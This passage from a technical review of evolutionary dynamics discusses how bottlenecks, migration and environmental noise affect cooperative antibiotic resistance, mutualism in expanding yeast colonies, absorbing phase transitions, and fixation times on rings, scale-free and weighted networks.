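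Well above $m_c$, migration restores resistance everywhere before the next bottleneck, so resistance is eradicated only if every deme loses its resistant cells in the same bottleneck. With 400 demes and $N_{th}=40$, this happens readily only if $K_+/K_-$ exceeds about 16,000.

Well below $m_c$, some migration helped clear resistance. During a harsh period, resistant cells sometimes take over a deme completely. If the deme is isolated, this is an absorbing state, and later bottlenecks cannot remove resistance because every survivor is resistant. Migration can bring sensitive cells back. In mild conditions nearly all migrants are sensitive, because they come from demes with thousands of sensitive cells and only about 40 resistant ones. Their descendants benefit from the shared protection, multiply and make resistant cells rare again, so a later bottleneck can remove the resistant cells.

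For this to work, sensitive migrants must arrive at least about as often as conditions change, so $m$ must be above roughly $\nu/K_+$, where $\nu$ is the average switching rate. The best migration rate lies between this value and $m_c$. In simulations with $K_+/K_-=400$, it was about three cells in 10,000 per generation. At that rate, resistance disappeared from the whole grid within 240 to 270 generations in 90 to 95% of runs. Without migration, it took more than 500 generations to disappear in 90% of runs.

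An earlier study of paired bacterial cultures found that moderate migration helped bacteria survive longer. Hernández-Navarro and colleagues see no contradiction with their own results. In both studies, migrants bring back a type that a deme has lost, but in theirs the returning type is the sensitive one, and its return exposes the resistant cells to the next bottleneck.

### When whole demes die out

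In these simulations, $K_-$ is high enough that no deme becomes empty. *Fixation and extinction in time-fluctuating spatially structured metapopulations* (Asker, Swailem and colleagues, 2025) allows harsher conditions. Its model has wild-type cells and mutants that grow slightly faster. Neither type provides a shared benefit, so the model concerns the loss of a type in general, not the loss of cooperation.

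At a constant carrying capacity $K$, a single deme dies out after about $e^K/K$ generations if $K$ is large. It sends out $mK$ migrants per generation, so it sends about

$$\psi = m\,e^K$$

before it dies out. If $\psi$ is below 1, demes empty faster than migrants can refill them, and the whole population goes extinct. If it is far above 1, empty demes are rare and only the competition between the two types matters. When one cell in 10,000 migrates per generation, $\psi=1$ at a capacity of about nine cells. A few more or fewer cells per deme make a great difference, because $\psi$ grows exponentially.

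Switching between mild and harsh conditions can take such a population back and forth across this boundary. Asker and colleagues identify conditions in which bottlenecks eliminate the mutants, which start in a single deme, with little risk of population extinction. Conditions that are too harsh for too long eliminate the whole population. They also find that when bottlenecks are weaker and no deme dies out, a mutant's fixation probability depends on the migration rate, unlike in a constant environment with the same symmetric migration.

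### From the model to the laboratory

Nobody had tested fluctuation-driven eradication in an experiment when the 2025 study appeared. Hernández-Navarro and colleagues explain that most laboratories grow bacteria in batches, transferring a small sample to fresh medium at regular intervals. Food and drug levels then change continuously, while the model assumes a constant drug supply. The population also spends no time in harsh conditions, because dilution is instantaneous and growth resumes at once.

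That last difference may matter less than they suggest. Their formula treats a bottleneck as a random draw, and a dilution is also a random draw. A dilution that left one resistant cell on average would leave none 37% of the time. It would not cause the further losses that occur during the harsh period, which raise that chance to 79% in the example. In the *E. coli* experiment of the previous section, random sampling left most wells without producers, but conditions did not alternate between mild and harsh.

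A closer test would use linked chemostats, each acting as a deme. Exchanging 0.001% to 10% of their volume every hour would cover the migration rates in the simulations. Microfluidic devices, which can hold 10 to 100 cells per compartment, are another option. If cells divide about once an hour, mild and harsh periods of around ten hours would be in the right range.

Several assumptions could fail in such a test, and the fixed volume probably matters more than the sharp threshold. Protection is likely to increase gradually with the amount of enzyme, but resistant cells would still become dangerously few as long as the two types balance at a fixed number of resistant cells. If the volume shrinks along with the population, however, fewer resistant cells are needed to reach the same concentration of enzyme, and their share at the balance need not change. *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of cooperative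 antimicrobial resistance in a population of fluctuating volume* (Hernández-Navarro, Asker and Mobilia, 2023) studied this case and found that the two types tend to coexist until chance eventually removes the resistant cells if the threshold concentration is low, or the sensitive cells if it is high.

The model also has no mutation, so a lost strategy cannot return. The 2025 study's justification is that resistance disappears within a few hundred generations, before mutations matter. This is reasonable for the simulated populations, which had at most about ten million cells, but harder to accept for the example with $10^{11}$ cells, where even one resistant mutant per 100 billion divisions would mean a new one every generation. The model also leaves out gene transfer between cells, although genes for β-lactamase are often on plasmids, small rings of DNA that many bacteria can pass to one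 another.

In the model, the infection persists even if resistance disappears. Each cell's fitness is measured relative to the average, so a population of only sensitive cells grows back to the full carrying capacity despite the drug. A stronger dose might then kill these cells, since no resistant cells remain to protect them, but the model does not include that step.

### Environmental noise that preserves both types

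Changing conditions can also help preserve coexistence. Unbiased noise in payoffs can help whichever strategy is rarer, as explained in the section on drift. In the resource model of Chen and colleagues, this effect counteracts swings that would otherwise make each strategy rare in turn.

Defectors deplete the resource but have the advantage when it is abundant, while cooperators restore it and have the advantage when it is scarce, so the population swings between the two strategies. In one version of this model without noise, the swings grow until the population consists almost entirely of one strategy for long stretches. In a finite population, each of these stretches would be a bottleneck for the rarer strategy. Enough noise in the availability of the resource makes the swings die down, and the population settles at a steady mixture.

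This requires very strong noise. For selection intensity 0.1 and cooperators that restore the resource as fast as defectors deplete it, Chen and colleagues' formula gives a required standard deviation of about 0.68, on a scale where the resource runs from 0 to 1. The balance lies at $3/7$, so the amount available would be below zero or above the maximum nearly half the time. Chen and colleagues allow such values to include extreme fluctuations. Their simulations also replace lost strategies, so they don't show how long coexistence would last.

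The two kinds of noise have opposite effects because they act on different things. Chen and colleagues change the payoffs at every step and keep the population size constant. In the antibiotic model, conditions stay harsh for several generations and the population itself shrinks, which brings resistant cells close to zero. (Noise at a fixed population size can also affect who wins. Ashcroft, Altrock and Galla (2014), in *Fixation in finite populations evolving in fluctuating environments*, found that switching between two games can give a mutant a better chance of taking over than either game alone.)

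Real conditions often worsen gradually, too. Mobilia (2026), in *Dynamics of fluctuating populations in multi-state switching environments*, added intermediate states between feast and famine. The two competing types grow at slightly different rates and share no benefit, so the slower one resembles a cooperator that bears a cost and helps nobody. The smaller the population, the better the slower type's chance of taking over. Mobilia's approximations give the following chances for a type that grows 2% more slowly and starts as half the population, when the extreme capacities are 50 and 450 and all states are equally common:

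| Environment | Slow switching | Fast switching |
|---|---|---|
| Two states | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Three states, middle capacity 250 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Three states, middle capacity 70 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

An intermediate state can therefore help or harm the slower type, depending on whether it raises or lowers the average population size. Simulations with three and five states agreed well with these approximations.

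Mobilia leaves cooperative resistance to future work, but the bottleneck formula suggests how a gradual decline would affect resistant cells. Suppose the carrying capacity falls 40-fold in two equal steps of about 6.3-fold each, with about ten generations between them. The resistant cells then have time to recover to about 40 before the second step. About six of them should survive each step, and the chance that none survives a given step is 0.002, compared with 0.37 for a single sudden 40-fold fall.

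## Small neighbourhoods inside large populations

The bottlenecks in the previous section last for a few generations, but a population spreading into empty territory has a permanent one at its edge, where only the individuals closest to open ground leave many descendants. Drift can therefore be strong even in a colony of many millions of cells. More generally, when individuals compete and reproduce locally, the strength of drift depends mostly on how many of them share a neighbourhood. This is also why chance could still favour producers at twice the cost when there were many small patches, and why demes could lose their resistant bacteria one at a time.

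### Sectors in a growing colony

In *Genetic drift at expanding frontiers promotes gene segregation* (2008), Hallatschek, Hersen and colleagues placed a drop of about a million *E. coli* cells on agar, half from each of two strains that differed only in the colour of a fluorescent protein. As the colony grew outwards, its edge broke up into sectors, each containing a single strain. The pattern behind the edge no longer changed.

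Only cells within about 70 micrometres of the edge passed on their genes to the next layer. In a colony one centimetre across, that ring covers about 3% of the area. Each new layer descends from the one just behind it, so chance differences build up. In a colony that started with about 1,000 cells, 5% of them from one strain, only two sectors of that strain reached the final edge.

The boundaries between sectors wander at random as the front advances. When two boundaries meet, the sector between them loses contact with the front. Along a straight front of fixed length, sectors are lost this way until one strain occupies the entire front. Around a circular colony, the growing circumference eventually separates the boundaries faster than they wander, and they stop meeting. Both strains then survive for as long as the colony grows, although most cells have neighbours only of their own strain.

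This separation can help cooperators. Van Dyken, Müller and colleagues (2013), in *Spatial population expansion promotes the evolution of cooperation*, grew cooperator yeast, which make the sugar-splitting enzyme invertase, with defectors that don't. They controlled how much cooperators were held back by adding a drug that slowed only their growth. In shaken flasks the cooperators declined from every starting share. On agar their share fell at first and then rose, because sectors of cooperators advanced faster than sectors of defectors and widened at their expense. On glucose, where invertase brings no benefit, the cooperators' share did not rise.

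Drift separated the strains in this experiment, but the cooperators gained from competition between sectors. When Van Dyken and colleagues simulated expansion along a line, where neighbouring groups cannot compete for open ground, cooperators never took over the front more often than a neutral type would.

### When partners need each other

Separation has the opposite effect if the two types do best together. In *Genetic drift opposes mutualism during spatial population expansion*, Müller, Neugeboren and colleagues (2014) engineered two yeast strains that feed each other. Each leaks an amino acid that the other cannot make, leucine from one strain and tryptophan from the other. As in the snowdrift game, whichever strain is rare has the advantage.

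Without either amino acid in the agar, neither strain could grow alone. Colonies that began with 15% or more of the leucine-requiring strain settled at about half of each, while those that began with 1% did not grow. The strains still separated a little, into patches with an average width of 52 micrometres. A patch cannot get much wider, because cells in the middle would receive too little from their partners outside. Müller and colleagues calculated the width as

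$$L=2\sqrt{l_a\,l_b},$$

where $l_a$, about 700 micrometres, is how far an amino acid spreads into a patch before cells use it up or it diffuses away. The length $l_b$, about 1 micrometre, describes how much the patch boundary wanders. The formula gives 53 micrometres.

The researchers then weakened the mutualism by adding both amino acids to the agar. Once the agar contained more than about a quarter of the amount needed for full growth, the strains separated into wide sectors. At that concentration a strain alone grows at only about a quarter of its maximum speed, so both strains would still have benefited from staying mixed. The colonies expanded more slowly than a model of a perfectly mixed front predicted.

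### The strength that mutualism needs

Before this experiment, Korolev and Nelson (2011), in *Competition and cooperation in one-dimensional stepping stone models*, had predicted that mutualism must exceed a critical strength to survive. They modelled a row of demes, each with $N$ individuals, a fraction $m$ of whom move to a neighbouring deme per generation. If $f$ is the local share of one species, then

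$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial t}=\underbrace{s\,(f^*-f)\,f(1-f)}_{\text{selection}}\;+\;\underbrace{D_s\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x^2}}_{\text{migration}}\;+\;\underbrace{\Gamma\,\sqrt{D_g\,f(1-f)}}_{\text{drift}} .$$

Selection, with strength $s$, pushes $f$ towards the coexistence point $f^*$. Migration evens out differences between neighbouring places, and $D_s$ is proportional to $m$. In the drift term, $\Gamma$ is random noise and $D_g$ is proportional to $1/N$.

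A rough argument gives the critical strength. A stretch of length $\ell$ contains a number of individuals proportional to $\ell/D_g$, so drift removes one of the species from it in a time of about $\ell/D_g$. Migration mixes the stretch in a time of about $\ell^2/D_s$. The two times are equal when $\ell=D_s/D_g$, and both are then $D_s/D_g^2$. On longer stretches, drift separates the species before migration can mix them. Mutualism therefore has to act within this time, which requires

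$$s\gtrsim\frac{D_g^2}{D_s}\;\propto\;\frac{1}{mN^2}.$$

Doubling the number of individuals per deme cuts the required strength to a quarter, and doubling migration halves it. (One sentence in the paper reverses this dependence, but the abstract and formulas match the version given here.) The number of demes does not appear in the formula for the required strength.

In simulations of 10,000 demes, each with 30 individuals and an average of one migrant per generation, the critical value was $s=0.109$ when both species benefited equally. At that value, each species would reproduce about 5.5% faster if surrounded entirely by the other. If all 300,000 individuals mixed freely, the barrier calculation for two strategies gives an exponent of $Ns/8$, or about 4,000, so coexistence would last on the order of $e^{4000}$ generations. For a single isolated deme the exponent is only 0.4, so drift dominates.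 With so little migration, the row of demes behaves much more like the single deme than like the freely mixing population. Below the critical value the species separate, although both can persist in different places for a long time.

Unequal benefits make mutualism more fragile because they move the coexistence point closer to one end of the frequency range, so a smaller fluctuation is enough to remove the rarer species locally.

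Dividing the population into small neighbourhoods also changes the stag hunt. In a long row of demes, drift first creates patches of cooperators and patches of defectors from almost any starting mixture, and one type then spreads into the other's patches. Cooperators win if the unstable point $x^*$ is below one half, whatever their initial share. The same condition determines whether $\rho_C>\rho_D$ in a large well-mixed stag hunt under weak selection.

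For their yeast, Müller and colleagues measured the quantities in $D_g^2/D_s$ separately and predicted that separation would begin at a quarter of the full amino acid concentration, which is where they observed it. This agreement supports only the order of magnitude, because the formula leaves out a numerical factor and because they measured the strength of mutualism by the largest value of the whole selection term, which in Korolev and Nelson's equation is only about a twentieth of $s$.

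### Absorbing phase transitions

The change at the critical strength is an absorbing phase transition, a switch between a state that persists and one that gives way to an absorbing state. Hinrichsen (2000), in *Nonequilibrium Critical Phenomena and Phase Transitions into Absorbing States*, illustrates this with the spread of an infection. Each site of a lattice is active (infected) or inactive (healthy). Active sites can activate their neighbours or become inactive, but activity never arises by itself, so a lattice without active sites stays that way. In a game, we can treat cooperators as the active sites and all-defection as the absorbing state.

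In the simplest case, called directed percolation, the sites form a line and each active site has two chances to activate a site in the next step, each succeeding with probability $p$. Activity can persist only when $p$ exceeds 0.645. A calculation based only on averages gives a threshold of 0.5, because it assumes that each active site has $2p$ successors on average. This is too low because neighbouring sites often activate the same target, so two successes produce only one active site.

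On a finite lattice, activity eventually dies out for any $p$ below 1, for the same reason that every finite mixture ends. The threshold determines how the time to extinction grows with the number of sites. Below it, clusters die out independently, and the time grows logarithmically. Above it, active regions keep reactivating their neighbours, so activity ends only when the whole lattice becomes inactive at nearly the same time, and the time grows exponentially. Well-mixed populations show the same logarithmic growth in the prisoner's dilemma and the same exponential growth in the snowdrift game.

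On a small lattice, one pattern changes gradually into the other. The boundary is sharp only on an infinite lattice, where activity above the threshold has a positive chance of lasting for ever.

Close to the threshold $p_c$, the share of active sites is proportional to $(p-p_c)^\beta$, where $\beta$ is about 0.276 on a line. Halving the distance to the threshold lowers the share by only 17%, so activity can look plentiful when it is close to collapse. A theory that ignores spatial correlations has $\beta=1$ and predicts that the share halves. Many models with different rules have the same $\beta$ and other exponents, and they form the directed percolation class, though the threshold differs from model to model.

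Korolev and Nelson found that mutualism with unequal benefits is lost through a transition of this class. When the benefits are exactly equal, the two species are equally likely to disappear locally, and this symmetry puts the transition in a different class, with $\beta=0.92$. Without selection there is no threshold, and the boundaries between areas move at random and disappear when they meet, as they do along a straight colony front.

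Directed percolation also describes the loss of cooperators in some games on a plane. *Directed percolation in higher-order social dilemmas* (2026) compares a game played in pairs with one played only in groups. Its simulations began with one cooperator on a triangular lattice of up to 4,096 by 4,096 sites and stopped before the cooperators could reach the edge. Both games had the exponents of directed percolation. Without spatial correlations, the threshold in both games would be a payoff of $S=0$, but on the lattice it was $S=0.038$ for the pairwise game and $S=0.262$ for the group game.

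### Cooperators, defectors and empty ground

A lattice can also have empty sites, so that the whole population may die out. Kim, Son and Park (2026), in *Effects of spatial environmental noise on evolution of cooperation*, placed cooperators and defectors on a line and let them play the donation game with their two neighbours, with $b=1$ and a cost $c$ between 0 and 1. The model repeatedly picks a site at random. If someone lives there, that individual dies with probability

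$$d=\frac{1}{1+A\,e^{\pi}},$$

where $\pi$ is its total payoff and $A$ is the quality of the environment. If the site is empty, the offspring of a neighbour fills it. One offspring in 100 switches strategy, so all-cooperation and all-defection are not absorbing. Only the empty line is.

Empty sites help cooperators here. When an individual dies on the border between a group of cooperators and a group of defectors, it leaves a gap that both groups grow into. Cooperators on the border are more likely to die than defectors, but their group usually grows faster. In a poor environment, defectors can barely maintain themselves, so cooperators fill most of the gap.

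Kim and colleagues then varied the environment by adding a random number with standard deviation $\sigma$ to $A$ at each site. In one version they drew new numbers at every time step. This widened both the range of conditions in which cooperators outnumbered defectors and the range in which the population died out.

Both effects arise because a fall in $A$ raises the death probability $d$ more than an equal rise in $A$ lowers it. For an individual with zero payoff, $d$ is 0.53 at $A=0.9$. If $A$ alternates between 0.4 and 1.4, $d$ alternates between 0.71 and 0.42 and averages 0.57. Noise therefore increases deaths, much as a worse environment would.

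The formulas of Kim and colleagues show why this favours cooperators. With $A=0.9$, $c=0.6$ and $\sigma=0.5$, noise lowers the growth rate of a group of defectors by about 60% and that of a group of cooperators by about 30%. The defectors' share of each gap falls from 32% to 21%. The formulas assume that $\sigma$ is small compared with $A$, which is hardly true here, but they roughly matched the boundaries in the simulations. If the average environment is already poor, the same noise kills cooperators and defectors alike.

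In the other version, each site kept its random number throughout. The boundary between mostly cooperators and mostly defectors hardly moved, even at $\sigma=0.5$. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the lack of spatial pattern in the numbers, which leaves no large good or bad areas. The time-varying noise had no spatial pattern either, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Part of the reason may be that bad sites stay mostly empty when conditions are fixed, so most individuals live on good sites and avoid much of the extra mortality.

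Fixed differences between sites still affected individual runs. At $A=0.9$ and $\sigma=0.5$, about one site in 27 has the model's minimum quality of 0.01. Nearly everyone dies at such a site, and on a line nobody can go around it. The share of cooperators varied widely between runs, even though its average barely changed. Kim and colleagues suggest testing fixed environments in which nearby sites are similar, which could be more realistic.

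### Fixation on a ring

A line of sites is a simple network, and joining its ends makes a ring on which every individual has two neighbours. In *Evolutionary games on cycles with strong selection*, Altrock, Traulsen and Nowak (2018) calculated how long takeovers last on a fully occupied ring.

The descendants of a lone mutant form a single block that can grow or shrink only at its two ends. Without selection, a successful takeover therefore takes $(N-1)N(N+1)/6$ steps on average, compared with $N(N-1)$ in a well-mixed population. For ten individuals that is 165 steps instead of 90, and for 100 it is about 167,000 instead of 9,900. The chance of takeover is still $1/N$.

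With selection, the order of birth and death matters a great deal. In simulations of ten individuals under very strong selection, a lone defector that took over needed this many steps on average:

| Game | Birth first | Death first |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma ($b=8$, $c=5$) | 16.9 | 48.4 |
| Snowdrift | 17.0 | 218.1 |

If birth comes first, one of the defectors at the ends of the block nearly always reproduces, because defectors next to a cooperator earn the most. Its offspring replaces the neighbouring cooperator half the time, so the block gains a member about every two steps. If death comes first, the block can grow only when one of the two cooperators beside it dies by chance, which happens on average once in five steps.

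In the snowdrift game with death first, strong selection favours neither strategy much overall. When a cooperator beside the block of defectors dies, a defector replaces it, and when a defector at the end of the block dies, a cooperator replaces it. The block is about as likely to shrink as to grow, much as it is under pure drift. In a well-mixed snowdrift game, by contrast, the takeover time grows without limit as selection strengthens. With some other snowdrift payoffs, a ring with birth first can also stay mixed permanently in the limit of infinitely strong selection.

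The ring can also protect cooperators entirely in that limit. A defector at the end of its block earns $b$ from its one cooperating neighbour, while a cooperator with two cooperating neighbours earns $2(b-c)$. If $b$ is more than twice $c$, the cooperator earns more, and the defectors cannot spread beyond a pair.

Lone cooperators and lone defectors have equal takeover times in well-mixed populations, but not on all networks. In *Absorption and fixation times for evolutionary processes on graphs*, Alcalde Cuesta, Guerberoff and Lozano Rojo (2026) show that, for types with constant fitness, this kind of symmetry holds only if everyone is connected to everyone else or the network is a ring. On other networks, a fitter mutant does not always take over faster, although it does once its fitness is high enough.

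They also studied mutants that sometimes replace all their neighbours at once. In a fully connected population with no fitness difference, this can leave the chance of takeover at $1/N$ while making successful takeovers $N-1$ times as fast. Fixation probability alone is therefore a poor predictor of how long a mixture will last.

### Networks with hubs

In many networks a few individuals, called hubs, have far more contacts than the rest. In a scale-free network, the share of individuals with $k$ contacts falls as $k^{-\nu}$, so a smaller $\nu$ means more and larger hubs. Assaf and Mobilia (2012), in *Metastability and anomalous fixation in evolutionary games on scale-free networks*, studied the snowdrift game on such networks under weak selection. At each step they picked a random connection, and if it joined a cooperator to a defector, one replaced the other.

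Hubs make the population behave like a smaller one, because a change at a single hub affects many neighbours. They also strengthen selection, though not enough to compensate. The logarithm of the coexistence time grows with $N$ as follows:

| $\nu$ | Logarithm of coexistence time grows as |
|---|---|
| above 4, or well-mixed | $N$ |
| 3.5 | $N^{0.8}$ |
| 3 | $\sqrt N\,\ln N$ |
| 2.5 | $N^{1/3}$ |

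At $\nu=2.5$, making the population 1,000 times larger multiplies the exponent by 10 instead of 1,000. The effective population size in the formula does not grow with $N$ at this value, so coexistence lasts longer in larger networks only because the hubs strengthen selection. Simulations with 400 to 4,000 individuals agreed with the predicted growth. Coexistence on these networks still becomes very long-lived, but only in far larger populations.

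### Unequal contacts and larger groups

Networks can also give a lone cooperator in the donation game a better chance of taking over than a lone defector, which never happens in a well-mixed population of fixed size. On a large network where everyone has the same small number of neighbours, this can happen under weak selection if each death comes before the birth that fills the vacancy and $b/c$ exceeds the number of neighbours. It cannot happen if birth comes first and individuals average their payoffs over their contacts.

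Chowdhury (2026), in *Protected domains and cooperative invasion on weighted networks*, shows that unequal contacts can remove this obstacle. If a network has at least six sites and a path that visits all of them, some choice of contact frequencies favours cooperators under weak selection whenever $b/c$ exceeds 1. On a path of five sites, $b/c$ must exceed 7. If the benefit does not exceed the cost, no choice of frequencies favours them.

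The six-site path works by dividing individuals into two groups of three. In each group, one site sends offspring to its neighbours but rarely receives any, so its strategy survives for a long time and the other two sites keep copying it. A group of cooperators earns $b-c$ per member and a group of defectors earns nothing, so the cooperators' group is more likely to convert the other. Drift is needed only for the first step, in which a lone cooperator takes over its own group.

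The design works at a $b/c$ close to 1 only if contact frequencies differ enormously. Individuals then nearly always copy others with the same strategy, which makes takeover very slow. The advantage also depends on where mutants appear. If they arise among newborns, they mostly land on sites that others often overwrite, and the five-site path never favours cooperators.

Many real interactions involve more than two people. Llabrés, Sadekar and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games*, represent each group as a link that joins several individuals. In their game, each additional cooperator in a group adds $\delta$ times as much benefit as the one before. If $\delta$ is below 1, cooperators and defectors can coexist, as in the snowdrift game. If it is above 1, the outcome can depend on the starting state, as in the stag hunt. Networks with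 hubs increased cooperation, but the effect depended on which individuals cooperated at the start and on whether individuals who belonged to many pairs also belonged to many larger groups.

When pairs and groups of three have opposite kinds of benefit, coexistence and full cooperation can both be stable in an infinite population. Suppose a quarter of games involve three players, $\delta$ is 0.5 in pairs and 1.73 in threes, and the first cooperator's contribution is worth 2.3 times its cost. According to the equations of Llabrés and colleagues, a well-mixed population then settles at 60% cooperators if it starts below 88%, and goes to full cooperation if it starts above that.

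This coexistence is weak in a finite population. With a cost of 1, $w=1$ and the Fermi rule, the barrier between 60% and 88% cooperation is 0.00036, so the exponent is only 3.6 even among 10,000 individuals. Chance would soon carry such a population past 88%, where selection favours full cooperation.
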